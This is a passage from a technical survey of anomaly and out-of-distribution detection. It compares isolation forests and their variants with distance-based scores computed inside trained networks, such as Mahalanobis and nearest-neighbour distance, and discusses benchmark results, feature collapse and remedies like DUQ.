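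### Anomalies between clusters

Forests also have difficulty with anomalies in the middle of the data, because these have to be separated from values on both sides. An anomaly at one end of a feature's range only has to be separated from values on one side.

In an isolation forest trained on the values 0, 1, 2, 3 and 6, the value 6 has the shortest expected path length, at 1.62, and the next shortest is 2.33. If a second group is added at 9, 10, 11 and 12, the value 6 is still 3 units from its nearest neighbour, while every other value is 1 unit from its own. But the expected path length for the value 6 doubles to 3.23, and the values at the two ends, 0 and 12, have shorter paths of 2.94. The forest therefore ranks these two ordinary values as more anomalous than the isolated one.

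A wider gap solves this, but larger groups need a wider gap. With four evenly spaced values on each side, the isolated value has the shortest path only if its distance from both groups is more than about 4 times the normal spacing. With 128 values on each side, the distance has to be about 17 times that spacing.

Zheng and colleagues prove a general version for unevenly spaced data. They compare the forest with the mean distance to the k nearest neighbours, using the widest gap U and the narrowest gap L between adjacent normal values. For n₀ normal values and n₁ anomalies, the table shows how far an anomaly must be from the normal values for each method to rank it first. Entries with "order" omit constant factors.

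| Position of the anomaly | Isolation forest | Mean distance to k neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Alone at one end | U²/L | U + (k − 1)(U − L)/2 |
| Alone in the middle | Order √(n₀U/L) | Order k(U − L) |
| In a group at one end | Order n₁²U/L | Order k(U − L) |

For example, if the gaps between normal values range from 0.1 to 1, the forest is sure to detect a single anomaly at the end only when it is more than 10 units away. For mean neighbour distance, the required distance is 2.8 units with k = 5 but 11.8 with k = 25. Zheng and colleagues conclude that forests are less sensitive to anomalies between clusters, while neighbour distance depends on a well-chosen k. Their results assume that U/L is at least √(n + 3), which they found to be true for nearly all features without repeated values in a large collection of classification datasets.

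New queries in a gap are even harder to detect, because they have no training example near them to attract splits. If the training values are only the two groups, 0 to 3 and 9 to 12, every query between 3 and 9 has an expected path length of 3.21, while the outermost values, 0 and 12, have 2.77. Moving the groups farther apart brings both path lengths closer to 2.83, but queries in the gap always have the longer path. The forest therefore never ranks a query in the gap as more anomalous than the outermost training examples, however wide the gap is. Yet if the model could take many different shapes between the two groups, its epistemic uncertainty is highest there.

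Marteau and colleagues found a similar "blind spot" in two dimensions. They trained a forest on 1,000 points spread evenly over a ring with an inner radius of 1.5 and an outer radius of 4. The AUROC was 0.925 for anomalies around one outer edge of the ring, but 0.441, slightly worse than chance, for anomalies around the empty centre. The centre is far from the training points, but its value on each feature is ordinary.

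### Artefacts of splitting one feature at a time

An isolation forest can also give low scores to empty regions beside a cluster. Cortes, in *An Introduction to Isolation Forests*, shows this with 1,000 points around (−1, −1), another 1,000 around (1, 1), and a single outlier at (−1, 1). The forest's score map contains "ghost" regions with low scores but no data, which extend from the clusters parallel to the axes.

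The ghosts follow from the same limit as the constant scores outside the data. If the first split for a query at (−1, 1) is on the horizontal feature, between the two clusters, the query ends up in the branch with the lower-left cluster. All later splits in that branch fall within the cluster's range, so the tree treats the query, which is far above that range, like a training point at the cluster's upper edge. If the first split is on the vertical feature, the tree treats the query like a point at the left edge of the other cluster. Either way, the forest gives it roughly the score of a point at the edge of a cluster.

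A query's direction from a cluster therefore affects its score. A query straight above the middle of the cluster is extreme on one feature and ordinary on the other, so the tree needs many splits on the second feature to isolate it. A query equally far away along a diagonal is extreme on both and takes fewer splits. Scores based on Euclidean distance would be much more similar for the two queries.

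Something similar happens when an anomaly is unusual on only one of many features. Dhouib, Wilms and Boes (2023), in *Distribution and volume based scoring for Isolation Forests*, generated 127 ordinary points with ten features, each uniform between 0 and 1, and one anomaly with a value of 1.05 on one feature and 0.5 on the others. Only about a tenth of the splits use the anomalous feature, and the average AUROC over 100 runs was 0.78.

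### Variants that address these problems

In *Extended Isolation Forest*, Hariri, Carrasco Kind and Brunner (2018) propose two ways to remove the artefacts. The first applies a random transformation, such as a rotation, to the data before building each tree, which averages out the bias. The second, which they prefer, replaces the horizontal and vertical cuts with cuts of random slope. In their two-dimensional examples, the resulting score maps no longer contain the artefacts.

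However, sloped cuts make the scores depend on the features' units again, because each cut uses a weighted sum of several features. In the hospital data from the previous section, blood pressure varies by 15 units and temperature by 0.5, so most cuts would divide the patients almost entirely by blood pressure. Users of extended forests therefore need to standardise the features first. The scores still level off far from the data, because every cut passes through the region that contains the training points, and a query moving away in a straight line eventually stays on the same side of each cut.

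**Distance within the leaf.** To deal with the blind spot, Marteau and colleagues store the mean of each leaf's training points and combine the usual score with the query's average distance to the means of the leaves it reaches. A query at the centre of the ring may reach a leaf as deep as an ordinary point's, but it is farther from the leaf's training points. Marteau and colleagues also note that polar coordinates would remove the blind spot in this example, though users rarely know the shape of their data well enough to choose them.

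Dhouib and colleagues keep the isolation forest's trees but replace path length with an estimate of density. Each leaf covers a box in feature space, and its estimated density is its share of the training points divided by its share of the total volume. A low density indicates an anomaly. With training values 0 to 3 and 9 to 12, any leaf containing a query at 6 is at least 3 units long, while the leaf around the training point at 1 is less than 2 units long. Leaf volume can therefore identify the gap even though path length cannot.

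In a test on points spread over a sphere with one anomaly at its centre, the standard isolation forest's AUROC fell sharply with more than two dimensions. Volume-based scoring did much better in three dimensions, but its AUROC also fell sharply as the dimension grew. A suggested explanation is that random trees in higher dimensions rarely split on enough different features to enclose the anomaly in its own box.

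**Weighting the trees.** Dhouib and colleagues also change how the forest combines its trees. In the example with ten features, a few trees isolate the anomaly very early, but the average over all trees hides this. Using only the tree with the highest anomaly score raised the AUROC from 0.78 to 0.98. A single unlucky tree can distort that score, so they also define rules between the average and the maximum that give early isolation extra weight.

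**Random networks.** *Deep Isolation Forest for Anomaly Detection* (2022) passes the data through many neural networks with random, untrained weights and builds ordinary isolation trees on the outputs. A straight cut in a network's output can correspond to a curved boundary in the original features, so an anomaly that is hard to isolate in the original data may be easy to isolate in some outputs, which shortens its average path. *Unsupervised Learning for Detection of Rare Driving Scenarios* (2025) describes the forest as n networks with t trees each, for a total of n × t trees. Because the networks are untrained, their outputs do not depend on the labels, unlike a classifier's learned features.

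*AIDA* (2022) combines isolation with distance more directly. It computes the distances from a query to the training points, then calculates the expected number of random splits needed to separate the query, at distance zero, from the others. Because the distances lie on a line, a formula gives this number without building any trees. For the training values 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10, with uniform splits, the expected path length is 2.72 for a query at −1 and 1.01 for one at −1,000. A query at 6.5, in the gap between 3 and 10, gets 1.56, which is shorter than the 2.18 for a query at 11. This corrects the isolation forest's failures both outside the range of the training data and in gaps within it, but the user again has to choose a metric and scale the features.

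### Small groups and growing training sets

Ting (2010), in *Adaptive Anomaly Detection using Isolation Forest*, argues that distance and density are the wrong basis for detecting anomalies that form groups. In Ting's example of 20 tightly packed points and 1,000 widely scattered ones, neighbour distance and density rank the scattered points as more anomalous. Ting and colleagues instead rank inputs by *mass*, the number of points in a region regardless of its size, which ranks the group of 20 as most anomalous. A burst of near-identical fraudulent card payments is a practical case of such a group, because the payments are close to each other but few compared with all payments. Ting and colleagues consider isolation forests a mass-based method too.

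Two of the isolation forest's inventors and a colleague made this argument about anomalies, not about a model's uncertainty. As with the isolated value 10, neighbour distance is the better guide to epistemic uncertainty if the 20 points have reliable labels, but the forest's ranking is better if they are corrupted records.

Isolation forest scores do not reliably fall as training data accumulate. If the subsample size ψ is fixed at 256, each tree uses 256 examples whether the training set has 10,000 or 10 million. The expected scores therefore stay the same if the distribution does, even though a model trained on the larger set has much less epistemic uncertainty. Nearest-neighbour distances with a fixed k would shrink as the training set grew.

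Setting ψ to the size of the whole training set doesn't fully solve this. Adding the value 11 to the five training values raises the score of a query at −1 from 0.50 to 0.53, because the query's expected path gets only slightly longer while c(ψ) grows proportionally more. Like LOF scores, forest scores therefore cannot show how much a model has learned from new data.

### Comparisons on tabular data

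Large comparisons do not show a consistent advantage for forests or for neighbour-based scores. ADBench, a 2022 benchmark by Han, Hu and colleagues, covers 57 datasets, most of them tabular. It includes 14 unsupervised methods, including the isolation forest, nearest-neighbour distance and LOF, and none was significantly better than the rest. Forests and neighbour distance also did not differ significantly on the real datasets in Gu and colleagues' earlier study.

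The type of anomaly matters more. *Unsupervised anomaly detection algorithms on real-world data*, by Bouman, Bukhsh and Heskes, tested more than 30 methods on 52 tabular datasets and divided the datasets into two groups according to which methods did well on them. The extended isolation forest did best on the "global" group, where anomalies lie in regions that are sparse compared with the whole dataset, and nearest-neighbour distance did best on the "local" group. A user who does not know which kind of anomaly to expect has no clear reason to prefer either method.

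| Comparison | Datasets | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ADBench | 57 | No unsupervised method significantly better than the rest |
| Bouman and colleagues, global group | Part of 52 | Extended isolation forest best |
| Bouman and colleagues, local group | Part of 52 | Nearest-neighbour distance best |
| Dhouib and colleagues, leaf volume | 34 from ADBench | Worse than the standard forest on average, best of all unsupervised methods on 6 |
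| Dhouib and colleagues, weighted trees | 34 from ADBench | Slightly better than the standard forest on average |

Dhouib and colleagues ran their variants on the 34 datasets for which ADBench reported an AUROC for every method they compared. Performance varied widely between datasets. Leaf volume beat every other unsupervised method on six of them but was poor on most of the others, and they could not predict which datasets would suit it. Giving extra weight to trees that isolated a point early helped slightly, but performance dropped sharply when the score came from the most extreme tree alone.

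They also failed to reproduce ADBench's results for the standard isolation forest, even with the benchmark's own code and scripts. Their AUROC differed from the published figures by 0.06 on average, and they could not explain why. They therefore advise caution when comparing their forest variants with the other methods, although the comparison between the forests themselves is unaffected. Small differences in published rankings are also weak grounds for choosing a method.

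All of these benchmarks test whether a score finds examples labelled as anomalies, not whether a predictive model is more uncertain, or more often wrong, on those examples. In the widely used Satellite dataset, for instance, the anomalies are the three smallest land-cover classes (damp grey soil, cotton crop and vegetation stubble). A classifier trained on labelled examples of all the classes could recognise cotton crop with little epistemic uncertainty, even if an isolation forest correctly ranked it as anomalous.

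## Distance measured inside a trained network

Even a small shift changes most of a photograph's pixel values, so a pattern can be closer in pixel distance to a blank image than to a slightly shifted copy of itself. For example, if a row of eight pixels alternates between black (0) and white (1), shifting the stripes sideways by one pixel produces a row √8 ≈ 2.83 away from the original, while a row of plain grey (0.5) is only 1.41 away.

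Counting the words that differ works no better for text. "What is my balance?" and "How much money do I have?" make the same request of a banking assistant but share no words, while "What is my name?" makes a different request and differs from the first by only one word.

Diers and Pigorsch (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Outlier Detection Methods*, note that popular outlier detectors suit tabular data, so users have to transform raw images first. A trained classifier can do this. Its last layer computes each class score as a weighted sum of the penultimate layer's activations. These sums can separate the classes only if the earlier layers have already moved them to different regions, so images of the same class tend to end up close together, wherever the object appears in the frame. The penultimate layer also has fewer values than the image. It has 2,048 activations in ResNet-50,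 a widely used image network, while a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values.

Distance measured inside a trained network depends on what the network learned to distinguish, which is a disadvantage because feature collapse can place an unusual input among the training examples.

### From a trained network to a score

The usual procedure has four steps.

1. Choose a layer, usually the penultimate one. A convolutional layer produces a grid of values for each of its channels, and averaging over the grid leaves one number per channel.
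2. Run the training examples through the network once, and store their activations or a summary of them.
3. Normalise the length of each vector, which usually helps with image classifiers, or leave it as it is.
4. Run a new input through the network and score its activations against the stored ones, with a threshold set on held-out examples.

ResNet-50's penultimate activations for ImageNet's 1.2 million training images take up about 10 gigabytes. A Mahalanobis detector needs only the 1,000 class means and one covariance matrix, which together take up about 25 megabytes.

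### Class-wise Mahalanobis distance

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the detector that later work usually calls "the" Mahalanobis method. Let f(x) be the activations for an input x, and let μ_c be their mean over the training examples of class c. The score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean:

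D²(x) = min_c (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c).

All classes share the covariance matrix Σ. Its estimate is the covariance of the training examples after subtracting each example's class mean. A separate matrix for each class would often be impossible to invert. CIFAR-100, for example, has 500 training images per class, which is too few for an invertible matrix if the network has 512 features.

The shared covariance also connects the detector to the classifier. If the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution with covariance Σ, the log ratio of two class probabilities is linear in f(x), because the squared terms are the same for both classes and cancel. An ordinary classifier's last layer has the same linear form. Lee and colleagues inferred that a trained network's features might be Gaussian, and found that choosing the class with the nearest mean was about as accurate as using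 the network's own output. But a classifier can have this linear form even if its features are not Gaussian, and *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* reports that the features of each class failed a statistical test of normality.

The squared terms that indicate an unfamiliar input cancel out of the class probabilities. Suppose a network has one feature and two equally common classes, with means of −1 and +1 and a standard deviation of 1 each. At +1, the second class has a probability of 88%. At +10, its probability is above 99.9999%, even though the input is nine standard deviations from the nearest class mean.

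The original detector also changed each pixel slightly in the direction that reduced the distance, and combined the distances from several layers in a weighted sum. The table shows what each step contributed for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with photographs of house numbers as the OOD inputs. ODIN is an earlier method that also perturbs the input, but takes its score from the class probabilities.

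| Score | AUROC | OOD images missed at a 5% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Largest class probability | 0.899 | 67.5% |
| ODIN | 0.967 | 13.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance, last layer | 0.939 | 45.5% |
| With perturbed inputs | 0.983 | 7.7% |
| With several layers | 0.984 | 8.6% |
| With both | 0.991 | 3.6% |

Distance alone did worse than ODIN. The additions made up the difference, but Lee and colleagues tuned them on a validation set that included images from the OOD dataset being tested, which real users do not have. When they instead tuned the detector on *adversarial* images (images like the training data, altered to fool the classifier), the results depended heavily on the dataset. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, the share of house-number images missed rose from 8.1% to 58.1%.

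### Near-OOD inputs and relative distance

House numbers look nothing like the objects in CIFAR-10, and Mahalanobis distance often failed on inputs closer to the training data, such as CIFAR-10 images given to a CIFAR-100 network, as Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) found in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*. They compared distances along each principal direction of the features. In the 120 directions with the largest variance, the OOD images were clearly farther away than ordinary ones. In the remaining directions the two groups were about equally far, and including those distances in the total hid the difference.

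Suppose two classes have means of −10 and +10 in one direction, with a standard deviation of 1, and identical distributions in 500 other directions. Those 500 directions contribute about 500 to any input's squared distance, with a standard deviation of 32. If an OOD input lies at +5 in the first direction, five standard deviations from the nearest class mean, that direction adds only 25, which is less than the standard deviation of the contribution from the other 500.

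*Relative Mahalanobis distance* subtracts a second squared distance, D₀²(x), measured to the overall mean with a covariance matrix that ignores the class labels:

RD(x) = min_c D_c²(x) − D₀²(x),

where D_c² is the squared distance to class c. In the 500 directions that the classes share, the two terms are nearly equal and cancel. In the first direction, the overall variance is 101 because it includes the gap between the classes, so D₀² is only 0.25. The relative score is therefore about 25 for the OOD input and about 0 for an ordinary one.

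Ren and colleagues tested both distances on images, DNA sequences and requests to a digital assistant. The table gives the AUROC. A network without task-specific training has no class probabilities, so the cells that require them are empty.

| Task and network | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis | Largest class probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10, trained from scratch | 0.749 | 0.810 | 0.801 |
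| CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10, pretrained vision transformer | 0.672 | 0.799 | – |
| The same transformer, fine-tuned | 0.944 | 0.931 | 0.923 |
| DNA sequences, trained from scratch | 0.531 | 0.690 | 0.665 |
| DNA sequences, pretrained language model | 0.485 | 0.604 | – |
| The same language model, fine-tuned | 0.559 | 0.720 | 0.720 |
| Assistant requests, pretrained language model | 0.755 | 0.920 | – |
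| The same language model, fine-tuned | 0.979 | 0.976 | 0.970 |

For networks trained from scratch, the correction raised the AUROC by up to 0.16 over plain distance. Its advantage over the largest class probability was at most 0.025.

Plain distance can also become less informative as training makes a network more accurate. On the DNA task, its AUROC fell from 0.662 after 50,000 training steps to 0.531 after 500,000, while the classifier's test accuracy rose from 82.2% to 85.7%. The relative score improved along with accuracy and then levelled off.

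A drawback of the cancellation is that an input that is unusual only in the directions shared by all classes gets a relative score near zero. In Kamoi and Kobayashi's experiment, directions that contributed little to classification were enough to detect house numbers, so a detector meant to catch every strange input should keep those directions. There is more reason to discount them when estimating epistemic uncertainty, since the prediction may hardly depend on them.

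### Deep nearest neighbours

Nearest-neighbour distance avoids the Gaussian assumption. In 2022, Sun and colleagues applied it to length-normalised activations from the penultimate layer, scoring each image by the distance to its k-th nearest training image. They tried ten values of k between 1 and 5,000 and chose 50 for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 and 1,000 for ImageNet.

The two training methods were the standard *cross-entropy* loss, which rewards a high probability for the correct class, and *supervised contrastive learning*, which moves the features of same-class images together and those of different classes apart. The table shows the average miss rate at a 5% false-alarm rate, followed by the AUROC. The *energy* score is computed from the class scores before they become probabilities.

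| Training and score | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, largest class probability | 57.7% / 0.909 | 67.0% / 0.820 |
| Cross-entropy, energy | 38.0% / 0.931 | 58.4% / 0.862 |
| Cross-entropy, Mahalanobis distance | 37.9% / 0.865 | 87.4% / 0.555 |
| Cross-entropy, nearest neighbours | 29.2% / 0.946 | 54.7% / 0.844 |
| Contrastive, Mahalanobis distance | 16.5% / 0.972 | 63.2% / 0.801 |
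| Contrastive, nearest neighbours | 11.1% / 0.979 | 38.5% / 0.909 |

Nearest-neighbour distance beat Mahalanobis distance in every pairing, but the evidence that it beats output scores is weaker. For the cross-entropy network on ImageNet, its lower average miss rate came entirely from one of the four OOD datasets, a collection of textures. It missed 10.9% of those images, while energy missed 53.7%. On the other three datasets, which contain plants, animals and scenes, it missed an average of 69% and energy missed 60%. The paper's main comparison with output scores also uses the contrastive network for nearest-neighbour distance and networks trained with other losses for the output scores, so part of the improvement comes from the network.

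The ranking of the two distances also did not hold in general. In Müller and Hein's later comparison of 44 ImageNet models, Mahalanobis distance had a lower average miss rate than nearest-neighbour distance, even before length normalisation.

Sun and colleagues also argued theoretically that, if OOD inputs are equally likely to fall anywhere outside the dense part of the training distribution, a threshold on the k-th distance gives the same results as the optimal rule applied to the estimated density. Near-OOD inputs fit this assumption poorly because they tend to cluster near the training data.

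The search added a modest amount of time. With all of ImageNet stored, scoring took 10.3 milliseconds per image, compared with 7.0 for reading the class probabilities. Storing only a random 1% of the images and reducing k from 1,000 to 10 eliminated the extra time and raised the contrastive network's miss rate only from 38.5% to 39.2%.

### Isolation forests on activations and class probabilities

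An isolation forest can also use activations as features. In the same contrastive CIFAR-10 network, Sun and colleagues obtained an AUROC of 0.770 with an isolation forest, 0.935 with LOF and 0.979 with nearest-neighbour distance. The forest's lower score is understandable because, with the usual height limit, a path through a tree involves at most eight of the network's 512 features, so small deviations spread over many features hardly shorten the path.

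Forests did better against Mahalanobis distance on medical images. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Skin Lesion Images with Deep Isolation Forest*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2020) used 25,331 images of eight kinds of lesion. They held out each kind in turn as OOD and trained a network on the other seven. For each known class, they grew a forest of 200 trees on the last convolutional layer's activations, and they scored a new image by the forest in which it looked most normal.

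The average AUROC over the eight experiments was 0.714 for the forests and 0.577 for Mahalanobis distance. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to lesions varying too much within each class for a single Gaussian to describe. Nearest-neighbour distance would also accommodate this variety, but they did not test it. A network trained to estimate its own confidence had a lower average AUROC than the forests, 0.678, but beat them on four of the eight lesion types. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the forests caught only 20% of the unfamiliar lesions, too few for a doctor to rely on.

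Diers and Pigorsch went one layer further and fitted forests to the class probabilities. They fine-tuned pretrained networks on five image datasets, fitted each forest to the network's predictions on validation images, and tested it on six OOD datasets. The forests' average AUROC was 0.85, the same as for the largest class probability. The forest scored higher on CIFAR-10 (0.92 against 0.89) but much lower on CIFAR-100 (0.71 against 0.86).

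A classifier trained on OOD examples (photographs of food) averaged 0.92 using the same probabilities, so the probabilities contained information that the forest did not use.

Class probabilities are poorly suited to measuring distance from the training data. In the earlier example with one feature, an input at +10 has nearly the same probabilities as a very typical member of the second class, so no detector that uses only the probabilities can flag it. A forest fitted to these probabilities detects unusual splits of probability between classes, which may equally come from aleatoric uncertainty.

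### What the layer, the training objective and pretraining change

Early layers of an image network respond to edges and textures, and later ones to whole objects. Lee and colleagues often detected OOD inputs better with earlier layers than with the last one, for instance on LSUN, a set of photographs of rooms and buildings. But for skin lesions, Li and colleagues got the highest AUROC from the last layer for seven of the eight held-out types. Both results make sense if the best layer is the one where the OOD inputs differ from the training data. Unfamiliar lesions share their colours and textures with familiar ones, so only the later layers are likely to separate them.

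Users rarely know in advance which kind of difference to expect. Combining layers avoids choosing a single layer, but requires a way to set their weights. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) revisits the multi-layer approach and warns that published results for the layer-combining version of the Mahalanobis detector should be treated with caution.

Using features from too deep in the network can worsen detection. Contrastive training adds a small *projection head* after the penultimate layer, and Sun and colleagues got worse detection from the head's 128 outputs than from the penultimate features on every OOD dataset. They suggest that the projection discards information.

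On CIFAR-10, contrastive training cut the miss rate of nearest-neighbour distance from 29.2% to 11.1% and that of Mahalanobis distance from 37.9% to 16.5%. Switching between the two scores made less difference. Contrastive training makes each class tighter, which leaves more empty space between classes, where unfamiliar inputs are easier to detect. However, the contrastive network trained for 500 passes through the data and the other for 100, so longer training may account for some of the improvement.

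Networks pretrained on a much larger dataset keep distinctions they would not learn from a small one. In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) raised the best AUROC for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 from 0.85 to 0.96 using vision transformers pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes. On a DNA benchmark, pretraining without labels raised the AUROC from 0.66 to 0.77.

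Ren and colleagues' results suggest that fine-tuning matters as much as pretraining. Before fine-tuning, their pretrained vision transformer had a lower AUROC with plain Mahalanobis distance than a network trained from scratch. Fine-tuning on CIFAR-100 raised its AUROC from 0.672 to 0.944, and the relative correction no longer helped. They argue that fine-tuning removes features unrelated to the task, leaving little for the correction to cancel.

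Pretraining can also weaken the link between distance and epistemic uncertainty. ImageNet-21k includes everyday animals and vehicles like those in CIFAR-10, so the pretrained network has already learned a good deal about the inputs that count as OOD. The detector measures distance only to the fine-tuning examples, so an input can be far from all of them even when pretraining has left the network little to learn about similar inputs.

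### Image benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

Current detectors fall into four groups, according to *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), a benchmark that uses mislabelled ImageNet images as especially difficult OOD inputs. One group uses only the classifier's outputs. Another, which includes ReAct, ASH and SCALE, alters the penultimate activations or the last layer's weights and then computes an output score. A third uses features and includes Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distance. The fourth combines features with class scores.

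OpenOOD is the usual benchmark for comparing all four groups. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) standardized the datasets and required users to tune detectors on OOD images from categories that do not appear in the test. This rules out the tuning that helped the original Mahalanobis detector.

| Training data | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | Handwritten digits, house numbers, textures, scenes |
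| ImageNet | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |

Zhang and colleagues grouped the OOD datasets for CIFAR-10 by content. ImageNet's 1,000 classes are too varied for that, so they grouped its OOD datasets by how difficult they were for existing detectors. The lower scores on near-OOD images are therefore partly a result of this grouping. None of the nearly 40 methods they compared was always the best.

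On near-OOD images, distance does at least as well as output scores in the most recent ImageNet comparisons. *MahaVar* (2026) adds a term to the Mahalanobis detector for how much an input's distances to the class means differ. An ordinary image is close to one class and far from the rest, whereas an unfamiliar one may be about equally far from all of them. Averaged over a ResNet-50 and two transformers, the method had the highest AUROC and the lowest miss rate on both SSB-hard and NINCO. The 16 other methods tested included the largest class probability, energy, ReAct, ASH and SCALE.

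On far-OOD images, *MahaVar* also came first on two of the three datasets, and on Textures it was marginally behind Mahalanobis++, the length-normalised version of Mahalanobis distance. The older version, without length normalisation, missed many simple synthetic images, although Müller and Hein cite earlier tests in which it gave excellent results on NINCO.

These rankings come from a paper that proposes the top-ranked method, and an average over three networks can hide differences in ranking between them. Published tables can also combine results from different sources. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) reports near-OOD and far-OOD results separately for three ImageNet networks, but it takes its figures from the original papers and the OpenOOD leaderboard, and leaves gaps where a paper did not report a measure.

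These comparisons test distance only against other scores from a single trained network, not against a deep ensemble, the standard estimate of epistemic uncertainty. In *probly*, a benchmark of uncertainty methods (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026), a deep ensemble of ResNet-50 networks clearly outperformed a single network's outputs on far-OOD ImageNet data. Beating one network's outputs is therefore a weaker result than beating an ensemble.

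OpenOOD also has a "full-spectrum" version, which adds blurred or restyled images of known classes and counts them as in-distribution. Zhang and colleagues found this version much harder for all current methods. The benchmark counts flagging a badly blurred dog as an error, but the high score may correctly indicate epistemic uncertainty if the network was trained on few such images and often misclassifies them.

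In object detection, a network has to find objects as well as name them, and an object it does not find never receives a distance score. Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025), in *FindMeIfYouCan*, adapted nearest-neighbour and Mahalanobis scores to individual objects, and sorted unfamiliar objects by their similarity to the known classes. Networks missed dissimilar objects more often, but were more likely to mistake similar ones, such as a fox when "dog" was a known class, for known objects. In one widely used test set, a network made no prediction on 59% of the images.

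## Feature collapse and the training constraints meant to prevent it

Feature collapse arises because a classifier is trained only to predict labels, so nothing in its training makes it keep information that the labels don't depend on. If it discards the only property that distinguishes an input from the training examples, the input's features end up among theirs. *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2020) explains this with a simple example.

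### A two-feature example

One illustration has two independent features, x₁ and x₂, each with a standard normal distribution. Apart from occasional noise, the label is the sign of x₁, so the best classifier ignores x₂.

Suppose the classifier's embedding is h(x) = x₁ and the training set has 10,000 examples. A query at (1, 1000) is about 996 units from the nearest training input, but its embedding is typically 0.0002 from the nearest training embedding. Its Mahalanobis distance from the mean is 1,000 in input space but 1 in embedding space. No score computed from the embedding can distinguish the query from the ordinary input (1, 0), because both have the same embedding.

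Whether this is a mistake depends on what x₂ measures. Van Amersfoort and colleagues point out that a value of 1,000 deserves attention if x₂ is a medical measurement, but not if it is the temperature on a distant planet. The training data cannot distinguish these cases, because they only show that x₂ has no effect on the label between about −4 and 4. If x₂ might matter beyond that range, epistemic uncertainty at (1, 1000) is high and the score does not reflect it.

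A network may also shrink a feature without removing it. If the embedding is (x₁, x₂/10,000), a query at (1, 10) is about 0.001 from the nearest training embedding. An ordinary input with x₁ = 3 is typically about 0.01 away, so nearest-neighbour distance ranks the ordinary input as more unusual. The query's Mahalanobis distance is still about 10, because whitening reverses any linear shrinking. This may partly explain why the low-variance components in Kamoi and Kobayashi's experiment detected house numbers so well. Whitening cannot recover a feature that the network has removed completely.

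### Neural collapse

*Neural collapse* is a related change late in training, when a network already classifies its training examples correctly but further training still lowers the loss. Jimenez and Katzfuss (2025), in *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks*, list four signs of it:

- The variation of features within each class shrinks towards zero.
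- The class means, measured from their common centre, become equally long and spread as far apart as possible.
- The weights of the last layer line up with the class means.
- The classifier ends up choosing the class with the nearest mean.

Neural collapse concerns training examples of the same class, whereas feature collapse can affect any inputs. A network trained on cats and dogs could map every training cat to one point and still map a mouse somewhere else, which would make the mouse easy to detect. But the network may cluster each class more tightly by discarding every difference that does not separate cats from dogs, including those between a cat and a mouse. In Jimenez and Katzfuss's illustration, the features of a cat and a mouse are far apart in the middle layers and almost identical in the penultimate one.

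### Bounding feature distance from both sides

The usual remedy is to tie distances between features to distances between inputs. A feature map h is *bi-Lipschitz* if there are positive constants L₁ and L₂ such that, for all inputs x and x′,

L₁ d(x, x′) ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L₂ d(x, x′),

where d is a distance between inputs.

The upper bound makes the map smooth. Without it, a barely visible change to an ordinary image could move its features far from the training data and cause a false alarm. The lower bound makes the map sensitive, so that different inputs cannot have the same features. The upper bound alone does not prevent collapse, because the embedding h(x) = x₁ satisfies it with L₂ = 1, and so does a constant embedding. With a lower bound of L₁ = 0.1, the embedding of the query at (1, 1000) would have to be at least 99 units from every training embedding.

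Even together, the two bounds only roughly preserve how inputs rank by distance from the training data. They guarantee that an unfamiliar query has a larger nearest-neighbour distance in feature space than a familiar one only if its nearest-neighbour distance in input space is more than L₂/L₁ times the familiar query's.

For images, the lower bound cannot hold for every pair of inputs. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, while a typical embedding has 512 dimensions. No continuous map from 3,072 dimensions to 512 gives every input different features. The bound can still hold on a lower-dimensional set that contains the natural images, but OOD inputs may lie outside that set.

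### DUQ and the gradient penalty

Van Amersfoort and colleagues' method, *deterministic uncertainty quantification* (DUQ), replaces the classifier's last layer with one centroid e_c for each class c. It multiplies the features f(x) by a learned matrix W_c and computes

K_c(x) = exp(−‖W_c f(x) − e_c‖² / (2nσ²)),

where n is the number of coordinates of the centroid and σ is a length-scale. The predicted class is the one with the largest K_c, and the uncertainty is the distance to its centroid. Training moves each example towards its own class's centroid and away from the others, while the centroids follow a running average of their classes' features.

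To discourage collapse, the training loss includes a *gradient penalty*,

λ (‖∇ₓ Σ_c K_c(x)‖² − 1)²,

which is smallest when the sum of the class scores changes at a rate of 1 as the input changes. The penalty is two-sided, so it punishes too little sensitivity as well as too much. On a toy dataset of two crescent-shaped classes, the network was confident far from the data without the penalty, and a one-sided version that only limited sensitivity did not help.

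The penalty controls only the length of one gradient, so it does not enforce the lower bound. In the two-feature example, that length can be 1 even if the network ignores x₂. Van Amersfoort and colleagues acknowledge this gap and call their explanation of why the penalty works "speculative".

With CIFAR-10 as training data and house numbers as OOD inputs, DUQ's penalty raised the AUROC from 0.861 to 0.927 but lowered accuracy from 94.2% to 93.2%. An ordinary classifier of the same design scored an AUROC of 0.906, and an ensemble of five scored 0.933. With small pictures of clothing as training data and handwritten digits as OOD inputs, the best penalty raised the AUROC only from 0.948 to 0.955, and stronger ones lowered it. The ensemble scored 0.861, so nearly all of DUQ's advantage over it came from the distance-based output.

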